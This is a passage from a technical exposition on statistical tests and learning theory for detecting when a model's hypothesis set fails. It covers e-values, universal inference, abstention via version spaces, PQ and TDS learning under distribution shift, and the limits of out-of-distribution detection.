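The natural logarithm of the payoff after t tosses is 0.223t minus 1.386 times half the imbalance between heads and tails, where 0.223 is the relative entropy per toss in nats (0.32 bits). For a fair coin, the imbalance typically grows only with the square root of t, so the first term outgrows the second. With 54 heads in 100 tosses, the payoff is about 19 million.

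A threshold of 20 guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If the coin is fair, the payoff reaches 20 within 20 tosses in 57% of runs and within 26 tosses in 75%. If one of the two hypotheses is true, only about 3% of runs ever reach a payoff of 20.

The general version of this method is universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020. Its payoff after t observations is

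Eₜ = q(x₁, ..., xₜ) / maxₕ p(x₁, ..., xₜ | h).

The numerator is the probability that a rival forecaster assigned to the data, and the denominator is the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigned to the same data. The rival may learn from earlier outcomes, provided it makes each forecast before seeing the outcome.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) describes an equivalent procedure that is close to exhaustive falsification. The predictor keeps a list of surviving hypotheses and rejects a hypothesis when the rival assigns the data at least 1/α times the probability that the hypothesis does. The list becomes empty exactly when Eₜ reaches 1/α. The predictor may make each rejection permanent, which can only speed up the alarm. As with typical sets, a false alarm requires the predictor to reject the true hypothesis, and the probability of ever doing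 so is at most α.

### Sources that no bet can expose

In statistics, the null is the set of hypotheses under test. Larsson and colleagues define the effective null as the family of all distributions under which every e-variable for the hypothesis set has an expected value of at most 1. These are exactly the distributions that no e-variable provides evidence against.

For a finite hypothesis set, the effective null is exactly the set of mixtures of the hypotheses, called their convex hull. In a mixture, one hypothesis is chosen at random, with fixed weights, and all the data come from it. For a single toss, the mixtures of the two coins include every coin with a heads probability between 0.2 and 0.8. For a pair of tosses, every mixture gives heads-tails and tails-heads a probability of 0.16 each. The fair coin gives each of them 0.25, so it lies outside the effective null.

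The blind spot is harmless when the data are a whole sequence. A source that picks the 0.2 or the 0.8 coin once and keeps tossing it is outside the hypothesis set, but every sequence it produces comes from a coin in the set. But if the source picks one of the coins anew for every toss, it behaves like a fair coin, and the predictor can detect it. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues make this distinction using 0.3 and 0.7 coins.

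Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, prove that for finitely many hypotheses and their mixtures, a bet with positive expected growth exists if and only if the source lies outside the mixtures. They also show that a bet can meet the stricter requirement of an expected payoff of exactly 1 under every hypothesis only if no weighted sum of the hypotheses, even with negative weights, reproduces the source. A single toss of the 0.9 coin fails this condition because 0.9 = 7/6 × 0.8 − 1/6 × 0.2, which is why the bet on this coin had an expected payoff of only 0.625 under the 0.2 coin. The pair bet against the fair coin meets the stricter requirement.

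With infinite hypothesis sets, the effective null can be surprisingly large. Suppose the set contains, for every number between 0 and 1, the hypothesis that this number is certain to occur. An e-variable then can't exceed 1 at any of these numbers, so no source on that interval is detectable. Another example from Larsson and colleagues is the set of all finite mixtures of bell curves. No bet against this set can detect the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, even though its relative entropy to each mixture is infinite. The mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily well, so it belongs to the effective null.

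### The numeraire

If the predictor suspects a particular source Q, it can look for the best bet against the set. Larsson and colleagues prove that there is always an e-variable X* such that, for every other e-variable X,

the expected value of X / X* under Q is at most 1.

This e-variable is called the numeraire, after the finance term for the portfolio against which all others are measured. It also has the highest expected logarithm of all e-variables if Q is the real source. The proof requires no assumptions about the hypothesis set or Q.

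When Q gives no probability to events that every hypothesis excludes, the numeraire is a likelihood ratio:

X* = q(x) / p*(x).

Here p* is the reverse information projection of Q, the member of the effective null with the smallest relative entropy from Q. The expected logarithm of the payoff equals that relative entropy. Finding the best bet therefore amounts to finding the undetectable source nearest to Q.

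Larsson and colleagues work through an example with two bell curves centred on −1 and 1, where the suspected source is symmetric around zero. By symmetry, p* is an even mixture of the two curves. The same argument applies to the two coins. For a block of t tosses, p* is the distribution of a source that picks a coin at random and tosses it t times. With t = 1, this matches the fair coin and the numeraire always pays 1. With t = 2, it pays 0.735 or 1.5625, so the pair bet was the best possible bet on two tosses. Longer blocks make better use of the data:

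| Tosses per block | Expected growth under a fair coin, in nats per toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.174 |
| ever longer | approaches 0.223 |

On a block of any fixed length, the numeraire pays at least as much as universal inference with the same suspected source, because p* never gives the data a higher probability than the best-fitting hypothesis does. For the two coins, the numeraire pays at most twice as much. With 54 heads in 100 tosses, it pays about 38 million and universal inference pays about 19 million.

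In return, universal inference has two advantages. First, it remains valid under every stopping rule, whereas recomputing the numeraire after each toss does not generally give an e-process. The example of the predictor that looked at the first toss of a pair before deciding whether to continue showed why. Second, adding a hypothesis to the set never increases universal inference's evidence against the set. Ramdas and Wang note that it can increase the numeraire's evidence, although a larger set should be harder to refute. After a single head, for example, the numeraire is 0.625 against the 0.8 coin alone but 1 against both coins together, while universal inference gives 0.625 in both cases.

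The numeraire for a block of tosses resembles a Bayes factor, the ratio of the average likelihoods of two sets of hypotheses. But the expected value of a Bayes factor is generally 1 only on average over the prior, and it may be greater than 1 under individual hypotheses. For the two coins, the ratio is an e-variable because the coins have equal weights.

### When every coin is in the set

A predictor's hypothesis set might contain coins of every bias from 0 to 1. The set is then misspecified only if the tosses influence each other or the bias changes over time. By de Finetti's theorem, the mixtures of these coins are exactly the exchangeable sources, which give a sequence the same probability regardless of the order of its outcomes. An e-process that is valid for every coin is therefore valid for every exchangeable source, so the predictor is in effect testing exchangeability.

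A predictor can bet on one toss at a time and reinvest its winnings. For these bets to be safe whatever has happened so far, its expected wealth after the next toss must be no higher than its current wealth under every hypothesis. This makes its wealth a non-negative supermartingale. If the set contains every coin, including those that almost always land heads and those that almost always land tails, neither outcome may multiply the wealth by more than 1, so the predictor's wealth can never rise.

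Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues explain this with the fork-convex hull. A mixture picks a hypothesis at the start, whereas a fork-convex combination may also switch between hypotheses partway through, depending on what has happened so far. The researchers prove that a non-negative supermartingale for a set of hypotheses is also one for the set's fork-convex hull, so it can't gain on average against any source in that hull. For the two coins, the hull contains every source whose chance of heads, given the past, stays between 0.2 and 0.8, including the fair coin. For coins of every bias, it contains every possible law over binary sequences. For example, a strictly alternating source is a limiting case of following each head with a coin almost certain to land tails, and each tail with a coin almost certain to land heads.

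An e-process can escape this limit because it has to satisfy a weaker condition: its expected value, as seen from the start, must be at most 1, but at some later point it may be expected to rise. In the two games against the two coins, suppose the 0.8 coin is real but tails are ahead. The next toss multiplies the lower wealth by 2.5 with probability 0.8 and by 0.625 with probability 0.2, so on average it more than doubles. This doesn't violate the definition, because tails rarely get ahead with the 0.8 coin, and every toss made when heads and tails are level cuts the lower wealth to 0.625 of its value.

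Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues use this freedom to detect Markov sources, in which the chance of heads depends on the previous toss. Their e-process is a form of universal inference. The denominator is the likelihood of the best-fitting coin. The numerator comes from a rival that forecasts one half for the first toss and then gives heads the probability

(times heads has followed the previous outcome + ½) / (times any toss has followed it + 1).

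If the source strictly alternates, this e-process passes 20 at the tenth toss and reaches about 17,000 after 20 tosses. It grows exponentially whenever the long-run frequency of heads after a head differs from the frequency after a tail. Having to learn the two frequencies reduces its logarithm by about ln t nats after t tosses, which is soon negligible beside the exponential growth. If the tosses are exchangeable, the e-process shrinks towards zero.

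The researchers applied the test to rainfall in North London over 4,404 days, 59% of which were wet. The test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the sequence of wet and dry days is exchangeable.

The test can also detect departures it was not designed for. In one simulation, the chance of heads was 0.1 for 5,000 tosses and 0.4 for the next 5,000. The tosses were independent, but a head was evidence that the second phase had begun, and over the whole run a head followed about 34% of heads and 22% of tails. The payoff fell during the first half and then climbed above 10²⁰. If the second phase went on indefinitely, the payoff would eventually shrink again, because the first phase would make up an ever smaller share of the data. A predictor that reports novelty when the payoff first crosses the threshold would already have done so, but one that looks only later must use the current payoff,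 because the highest payoff so far is not an e-process.

Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, made supermartingales useful again by releasing the data in pairs. The predictor first learns which two outcomes occurred, but not their order, and then bets on the order. Every exchangeable source makes heads-tails and tails-heads equally likely, so the same bet is fair under the whole hypothesis set. It multiplies the predictor's wealth by twice the probability that the predictor gave to the correct order. The method also works for continuous measurements, and Saha and Ramdas prove that the wealth grows exponentially for a broad class of Markov sources. However, the predictor may stop only after an even number of observations, and it learns nothing from pairs of identical outcomes. The method would not help with the two-coin example, because a fair coin also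 makes both orders equally likely.

### The cost of a wrong guess

The false-alarm guarantee holds whatever bets the predictor chooses, but the chance of detecting a false hypothesis depends on those bets. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of a fair-coin hypothesis that bets on a heads probability of 0.6. The test rejects the hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20 and stops without rejecting it if the wealth falls to 0.05. When the real probability was 0.6, the test rejected the fair coin in 96% of runs and needed 139 tosses on average. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 for similar error rates. When the real probability was 0.55, the test rejected in only about half of the runs, and the average length rose to 235 tosses. A bet on 0.6 neither gains nor loses on average when the real probability is 0.55, so which limit the wealth reaches first is a matter of chance.

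A predictor that doesn't know what to expect can spread its money over many possibilities. If it tests the two-coin set with a rival that gives equal weight to every heads probability, universal inference pays 3.3 million after 54 heads in 100 tosses, compared with 19 million for the fair-coin rival. The new rival makes the same forecasts as the catch-all hypothesis of a coin with unknown bias, but the alarm no longer depends on prior probabilities. The payout is about six times smaller, but the predictor can now also detect coins with a heads probability of 0.3 or 0.9, against which the fair-coin rival would lose money in the long run.

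It still can't detect a source that repeats four heads and a tail forever. Heads come up 80% of the time, so no coin fits better than the 0.8 coin, and after 100 tosses the payoff is only about 0.1. A rival that predicts each toss from the previous one would gain about 0.05 nats per toss in the long run, because a tail never follows a tail. One that uses the last four tosses would eventually predict the pattern perfectly and gain 0.5 nats per toss.

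Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues show that their Markov e-process, which remembers only one toss, cannot detect a source that alternates between two heads and two tails. Its payoff shrinks to zero, and a count of successive pairs fails to detect the source too. They suggest dividing the initial money among rivals with memories of 1, 2, 3 and more tosses, in shares of 6/(π²k²) for memory length k. These shares add up to 1, so the combined payoff is still an e-process. The rival with a memory of two receives 15% of the money, which delays the alarm only slightly once its wealth grows exponentially. However, the general allowance for learning the frequencies doubles with each extra toss of memory, from about ln t nats to 2 ln t, 4 ln t and so on.

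The rival can also be a machine-learning system that searches for patterns as the data arrive. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but there may be no proof that such a system will detect a given kind of departure. Some departures are undetectable for any rival. If the first toss has a heads probability of 0.1 and all later tosses have 0.2, the sequence is not exchangeable, but the only evidence of this is a single toss.

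## Abstaining where the surviving hypotheses disagree

The checks and bets described so far test whether a hypothesis set can account for a stream of observations. In labelled prediction, a program receives an input, such as the weight of a parcel, and predicts its label, such as the postage rate. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible input a label. The program can then make a narrower check of whether its hypothesis set determines the label of the current input.

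The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the labelled data so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, used this idea in a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by eliminating candidates that conflicted with new examples. A predictor can use the version space to decide when to abstain. It predicts a label if all the surviving hypotheses agree on it, and abstains otherwise. If the hypothesis set contains the true rule and the labels contain no errors, the true rule always survives, so a unanimous answer is always correct.

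### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces KWIK, a model of learning built around this policy. An environment chooses the inputs and may present them in the worst order for the program. For each input, the program either predicts the label or abstains, and it sees the true label only if it abstains. A single inaccurate prediction fails the whole run, and the number of abstentions must stay within a fixed bound.

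For a finite hypothesis set and error-free labels, Li and colleagues give the enumeration algorithm:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the version space.
2. For a new input, collect the labels that the surviving hypotheses give it.
3. If there is one label, predict it.
4. If there are several, abstain, observe the true label and remove every hypothesis that gave a different one.
5. If there are none, because no hypothesis survives, report that the true rule is outside the set.

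Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, because the surviving hypotheses disagreed and can't all have been right. Once only one is left, no disagreement is possible, so a program that starts with |H| hypotheses abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

The program may use up this allowance if observations arrive in an unhelpful order. Suppose the higher postage rate starts at a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 10, which gives ten hypotheses, and the true cut-off is 10. If parcels of 1 kg to 9 kg arrive in increasing order, the program abstains on all nine and rules out only one cut-off each time. A program that could choose which parcels to ask about would start in the middle and need at most four answers.

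The bound is still useful when there are far fewer hypotheses than inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to prevent it. With ten patrons, there are 90 hypotheses about who fills these two roles, so the program abstains at most 89 times. A program that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might have to see all 1,024 groups.

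A program that never makes a mistake may have to abstain many times, though. Suppose a rule answers "yes" only if certain features are all present. With 40 features, a program that guesses "no" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK program may need on the order of a million abstentions. And if the postage cut-off can be any number, new weights can keep falling in the remaining gap, so the number of abstentions has no finite bound.

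In the two-coin example, the version space doesn't help because no toss contradicts either hypothesis. Li and colleagues handle a coin of unknown bias by abstaining until the observed frequency is reliable. Their formula requires 185 abstentions to estimate the chance of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

### Unsettled inputs and unfamiliar ones

Suppose the hypothesis set of the program described earlier, which was given a 2 kg parcel at the ordinary rate (label 0) and a 5 kg parcel at the higher rate (label 1), contains every possible cut-off. The program abstains at 3 kg, where the surviving cut-offs disagree, but they all put a 100 kg parcel at the higher rate. It therefore gives an answer for the 100 kg parcel, although the heaviest parcel in its data weighed only 5 kg.

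Disagreement thus detects inputs whose labels are unsettled, which may be ordinary inputs, and it can miss inputs that are unlike anything in the data. Whether a label is unsettled depends on the hypothesis set. If the set also included rules with a second cut-off, above which the ordinary rate applies again, some surviving rules would assign that rate to the 100 kg parcel and the program would abstain. It would also abstain at 6 kg, only slightly above a weight it has seen. To recognise that 100 kg is an unusual weight, the program would instead have to learn where inputs normally fall.

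### Unanimous and wrong

Suppose the carrier treats anything above 30 kg as freight and charges the ordinary rate for it. No single cut-off describes this policy, so the hypothesis set is misspecified, but the surviving hypotheses still all predict the higher rate for a 100 kg parcel. If the program is given that parcel's true label, the version space becomes empty (exhaustive falsification), because no single cut-off gives label 1 at 5 kg and label 0 at 100 kg. Until then, the program can confidently give the wrong rate for any number of parcels above 30 kg.

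In the KWIK protocol, the program never sees that label, because it sees labels only when it abstains. With only two possible labels, the enumeration algorithm can never reach step 5. It abstains only if each label is predicted by at least one remaining hypothesis, so some hypothesis survives whichever label is right. The bound on abstentions still holds for a misspecified set, but the accuracy guarantee does not.

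With more than two labels, the correct label can rule out every surviving hypothesis even when they disagree. Li and colleagues describe a program that considers two kinds of numerical rule. One gives the input's distance from an unknown point, and the other is a straight line. After the program receives the examples that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4, only one rule of each kind survives. For input 1, the distance rule predicts 3 and the line predicts 5/3, so the program abstains. In their example the answer is 3. If it had been 1, both rules would have failed, showing that the program's hypothesis set was inadequate.

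With two labels, a practical remedy is to check a random sample of the confident predictions. A single mistake shows that the hypothesis set doesn't contain the true rule, because every surviving hypothesis made the same mistake. If 2% of the confident predictions are wrong and the user checks 1% of them, the first mistake is found after about 5,000 predictions on average. Labelling errors make this check less reliable, since one wrong label can eliminate the true rule and later leave the version space empty even though the hypothesis set contained it.

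### Random examples and the cost of certainty

Disputed inputs become rarer as training examples accumulate, provided the training inputs are random draws and future inputs come from the same source. With 99 training parcels of uniformly random weight, the gap around the cut-off contains about 2% of future parcels on average. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) that for any finite hypothesis set, the share of inputs on which the unanimity policy abstains shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

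They also proved that no other policy that is certain never to err can answer more often. If a policy answers where the survivors disagree, at least one survivor contradicts the answer, and that survivor might be the true rule. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) therefore gives the best possible coverage, or share of inputs answered, as one minus the probability that the survivors disagree on an input.

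This guarantee does not generally hold for infinite hypothesis sets. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that coverage can be zero for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight boundary. Suppose all inputs lie on a circle and have the same label. A straight line can separate any new point from all the training points, so some surviving hypothesis always gives the new point the other label. Substantial coverage can be guaranteed for more favourable distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves.

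Another obstacle is that listing the version space can take exponential memory, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out. El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid the list for linear classifiers. Their program adds the new input to the training data with each label in turn and checks whether a straight boundary still fits. It abstains if one fits in both cases.

### Using unlabelled test inputs

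The unanimity policy does not use the overall distribution of test inputs. Suppose the hypotheses give label 1 inside some interval of a line and label 0 elsewhere, and all the training labels are 0. A small interval could lie in any gap between training inputs, so the program abstains on every new input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how unlabelled test inputs help. The true interval can lie in only one gap, so if the program abstains in every gap that contains more than ten test inputs and answers 0 elsewhere, it makes at most ten errors.

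Their model is PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The program receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. If f is the true rule, the program must ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that

P(x outside S) + Q(x in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first term limits rejections under P, because if the test inputs are completely different from the training inputs, the program may have to reject all of them. The model places no restriction on Q, which an adversary may choose, but it assumes that f stays the same and belongs to the hypothesis set.

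Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train h on the labelled data.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If the disagreement affects at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop. Otherwise, reject all inputs on which the two classifiers differ and return to step 2.

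Suppose h has a parcel cut-off of 3.5 kg. If a fifth of the test parcels weigh between 3 and 3.4 kg, a cut-off of 2.9 kg fits the training data equally well but labels them all differently, so the program rejects that range. A single 3 kg parcel among 1,000 would not trigger a rejection at ε = 1%, although the unanimity policy would abstain on it. Rejectron would accept 100 kg parcels even if every test parcel weighed that much.

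The error guarantee follows from the stopping rule. Both f and h fit the training data, so step 2 considers f. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, it would disagree with f on those inputs and the algorithm would keep running. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, so with enough data it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

These guarantees need a lot of data. For single cut-offs and a δ of 5%, a million inputs of each kind guarantee at most 1.1% rejections under P and 2.2% errors under Q, but with 10,000 the limits are 9.4% and 19%. The limits shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs of each kind, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If even the best rule in the hypothesis set is wrong on a fraction η of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections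 below the order of √η, so an η of 1% can lead to rates of around 10%.

Rejectron needs at most 1/ε rounds, because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. But every round has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset, which is NP-hard even for some simple hypothesis sets. Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable agnostic learning. For rules that require several features at once, PQ learning is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (rules of the form "A and B, or C and D"). Most researchers expect learning DNF formulas to be intractable.

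Approximate versions can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lowercase handwritten letters and tested it on a mix of lowercase and uppercase. A variant of their algorithm that uses no labels rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the rest. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) turned the idea into a test for shifts that make a classifier unreliable. The test trains an ensemble to match the classifier's predictions on the training data but disagree with them as much as possible on the new data.

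### Injected inputs in a stream

PQ learning requires the test inputs in advance. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues studied a stream in which an adversary adds inputs to random draws from a clean source. All labels follow a rule in the hypothesis set, and the program sees each label after it predicts or abstains. Every mistake counts against the program, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The program never finds out which inputs are clean.

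If the program is given the clean distribution, the bounds for single cut-offs and a million inputs are 48 mistakes and an expected two abstentions on clean inputs, even though no finite bound is possible when the adversary chooses every input. The algorithm tracks how likely the surviving hypotheses are to disagree about a fresh clean input. While the gap around the cut-off is wide, it guesses, because a mistake then eliminates much of the gap. It abstains only once the gap contains less than a millionth of the clean distribution, so it rarely abstains on clean inputs.

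When the clean distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance, the best balanced result is on the order of √T mistakes and √T abstentions for T inputs, or about 1,000 of each for a million inputs. Blanchard and colleagues proved this with matching upper and lower bounds.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the program reject the entire test set. A TDS learner, as they call it, receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, and must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

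- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The predictor may accept inputs from a new distribution if its classifier still works there, and it may reject inputs after a harmless shift. Acceptance therefore certifies accuracy but does not show that the inputs are familiar.

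One of their methods uses disagreement to judge the test set as a whole. Suppose the true boundary is a line through the centre of a plane, and the training data determine its direction to within one degree either way. The surviving hypotheses then disagree only in two narrow wedges, which contain about 1.1% of inputs if inputs are equally common in every direction from the centre. If 30% of the test inputs fall in the wedges, the program rejects the whole test set.

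The other method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. The program rejects the test set if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much from its training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works if two polynomials bound the true rule from above and below, and the average squared gap between them is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is a polynomial, so matching moments keep its average small on the test distribution too. However, the number of moments grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million with 100 coordinates and degree 4.

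Both methods rely on a convenient training distribution, such as a bell curve. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* also shows that some sets are much harder to learn in this model than without a shift. For convex regions in d dimensions, the running time must grow exponentially with d, whereas learning without a shift takes time exponential in roughly √d.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for broad classes of nonconvex regression problems, including a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Its guarantee requires training inputs that are bounded and have well-behaved tails.

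For PQ learning, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms under specific training distributions. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended these to many more rules by requiring the enclosing polynomials to have only a small average gap, not a small average squared gap. Their algorithm first fits a classifier. It then searches for a polynomial that, on inputs with a given predicted label, takes much larger values in the test data than in the training data. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is large, which removes far more of the test distribution than of the training distribution, and repeats the search.

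When all combinations of d yes/no features are equally likely in training, the running time for DNF formulas of size s falls from about d^(√s) to about d^(log² s), which nearly matches the time for ordinary learning. The improvement appears only for large formulas. If logarithms are base 2 and all hidden factors are 1, s must exceed 65,536.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that if an algorithm must work for every training distribution, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning. When a TDS learner rejects a test set of m inputs, its behaviour differs from what it would do on m training inputs. Replacing the inputs one at a time must change its acceptance probability by at least about 1/m at some step, so the learner can tell slightly better than chance which source a single input came from. The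 researchers amplify this weak signal by dividing the input space into regions of three kinds:

- Where the TDS learner accepts, the program uses its classifier.
- Where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs, the program abstains.
- Where training inputs greatly outnumber test inputs, any label will do, since few test inputs fall there.

TDS learning of linear classifiers without assumptions about the training distribution is therefore at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. The hardness disappears if, before seeing the test set, the program may request labels for inputs it chooses.

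The strongest result for imperfect hypothesis sets is from November 2026. Earlier guarantees limited the test error to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the smallest training error of any rule in the set and λ is the smallest sum of training and test error for a single rule. Without any shift, λ is twice opt, so a set whose best rule errs 5% of the time yields a limit of 15% plus ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead requires that for every rule f in the set,

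share of test inputs on which h and f disagree ≤ training error of f + ε.

The test error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus the test error of f. Choosing the f with the smallest combined error limits the test error of h to λ + ε, or 10% plus ε in the example. The program can check the new criterion without test labels. Stavropoulos also showed that an efficient algorithm for this criterion would yield an efficient algorithm for ordinary learning with an imperfect set, which reaches an error of 5% plus ε.

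λ depends on the test labels, so the program cannot determine its size. Suppose the training parcels all weigh less than 30 kg and split evenly around a cut-off of 4 kg, while half the test parcels are freight at the ordinary rate and the rest resemble the training parcels. The best single cut-off is perfect in training and wrong on half the test set, so λ is 50%. Under the earlier guarantee, a program could accept this test set and mislabel every freight parcel. Stavropoulos's criterion would make it reject the set. The 4 kg cut-off has no training error, so h would have to agree with it on nearly all test parcels. But h would then disagree with a cut-off above all the weights on about 75% of them, even though that rule's training error is only 50%. Neither version helps if the test weights have the same distribution as the training weights but the carrier has moved the cut-off from 4 to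 6 kg, because completeness then forces the program to accept.

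## Learning the limits of the familiar from familiar examples alone

The exact membership test starts from a known set of items, but in many applications the designer has only examples of familiar items, not a complete list. A program then has to learn the indicator function of the familiar set from examples for which the answer is always 1. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who remarked in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but less reasonable to discuss that of non-elephants.

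### Two distributions and a risk

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe OOD detection with a pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs. The program knows which pairs are possible but not which one is real. It draws examples from the familiar distribution only, and returns a set of inputs to accept. During testing, each input comes from the unfamiliar distribution with probability α. The risk of the accepted set is

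R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out,

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the program rejects (false alarms) and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. For example, if α is 10% and the program rejects 5% of familiar inputs and accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones, the risk is 6.5%.

Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any ε and δ, there is a number N such that, for every possible pair, the risk after N examples is within ε of the lowest achievable risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Under non-uniform learnability, the program determines when to stop taking examples. The number it takes may depend on the pair and have no upper limit, but the program must eventually stop and meet the same standard.

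### No single rule for both distributions

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy when α is unknown. For every possible pair and every α,

lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out,

where each minimum is taken separately over the rules in the hypothesis set. The condition requires, in effect, that a single rule can be best for both distributions at once.

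The two-coin example shows how this can fail. Suppose familiar tosses come from the 0.8 coin and unfamiliar ones from a fair coin, and the program must judge each toss separately. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half the tosses are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts heads and rejects tails, and its risk is 35%. The best rule accepts everything if 10% of tosses are unfamiliar and rejects everything if 90% are. A program that has seen only familiar tosses can't tell what share will be unfamiliar.

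Fang and colleagues proved that if every pair of distributions is possible, no hypothesis set makes detection learnable, except in the trivial case where all its rules accept the same inputs.

They then considered pairs with disjoint supports, where no input can come from both distributions. The VC dimension of a hypothesis set is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from labelled examples of both classes. But Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable across all disjoint pairs if the VC dimension is finite, at least one rule rejects each input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. Most neural networks of fixed size meet these conditions. Similar results hold when the detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

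The theorem does not apply if there are finitely many possible inputs. With one familiar class and a hypothesis set that includes the rule "accept everything", detection is then learnable exactly when the set contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. The finite case has little practical value. The number of possible 32 × 32 pixel colour images with 256 levels per colour has about 7,400 digits, and a program that assumes nothing about how images resemble each other can accept only those it has seen.

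A more useful exception restricts the possible familiar distributions to a finite list. Fang and colleagues proved that, if the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has one rule that is nearly optimal for it and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. A designer therefore needs to know something about what unfamiliar inputs could look like, even though the program trains only on familiar ones.

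### A gap too narrow to see

Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the result for disjoint supports by showing that detection is impossible even when the hypothesis set is unrestricted and the program can choose its own sample size.

The proof uses familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a tiny gap. The unfamiliar source always produces the same number y, somewhere in the gap. If the gap is narrow enough, the program will almost certainly receive the same examples as it would with no gap, so it cannot use them to work out where y is. If the program accepts most of the interval, it will usually accept y, and if it rejects most of the interval, it will reject most familiar inputs. Letting the program collect more examples does not help, because the gap can be made narrower still for any sample size the program is likely to use.

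Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that no program can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all disjoint pairs. Their construction in fact supports a stronger limit. Let a be the average share of the interval that the program accepts. There must be some y that it accepts with probability at least a. With a tiny gap around this y, the risk is at least about

(1 − α)(1 − a) + αa,

which is never below the smaller of α and 1 − α. A program can match this limit without looking at any data, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. If 10% of test inputs are unfamiliar, the limit is a risk of 10%, compared with 9% from the published formula. If half are unfamiliar, it is 50% instead of 25%.

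The rules needed for this example each exclude a single number, so their VC dimension is only 1. Garov and Chaudhuri thus disproved an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable with any hypothesis set of finite VC dimension, as long as each pair of distributions has a rule that suits both.

### Accepting only what cannot be unfamiliar

Detection becomes possible if the designer can rule out such narrow gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general method, the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure:

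1. List every pair whose familiar distribution could have produced the examples.
2. For each of these pairs, find the support of the unfamiliar distribution.
3. Accept only inputs that lie outside all of these supports.

The real pair is always on the list, so the program never accepts an unfamiliar input and errs only by rejecting familiar ones. This is the same caution as in the unanimity policy for abstaining, applied to a single label.

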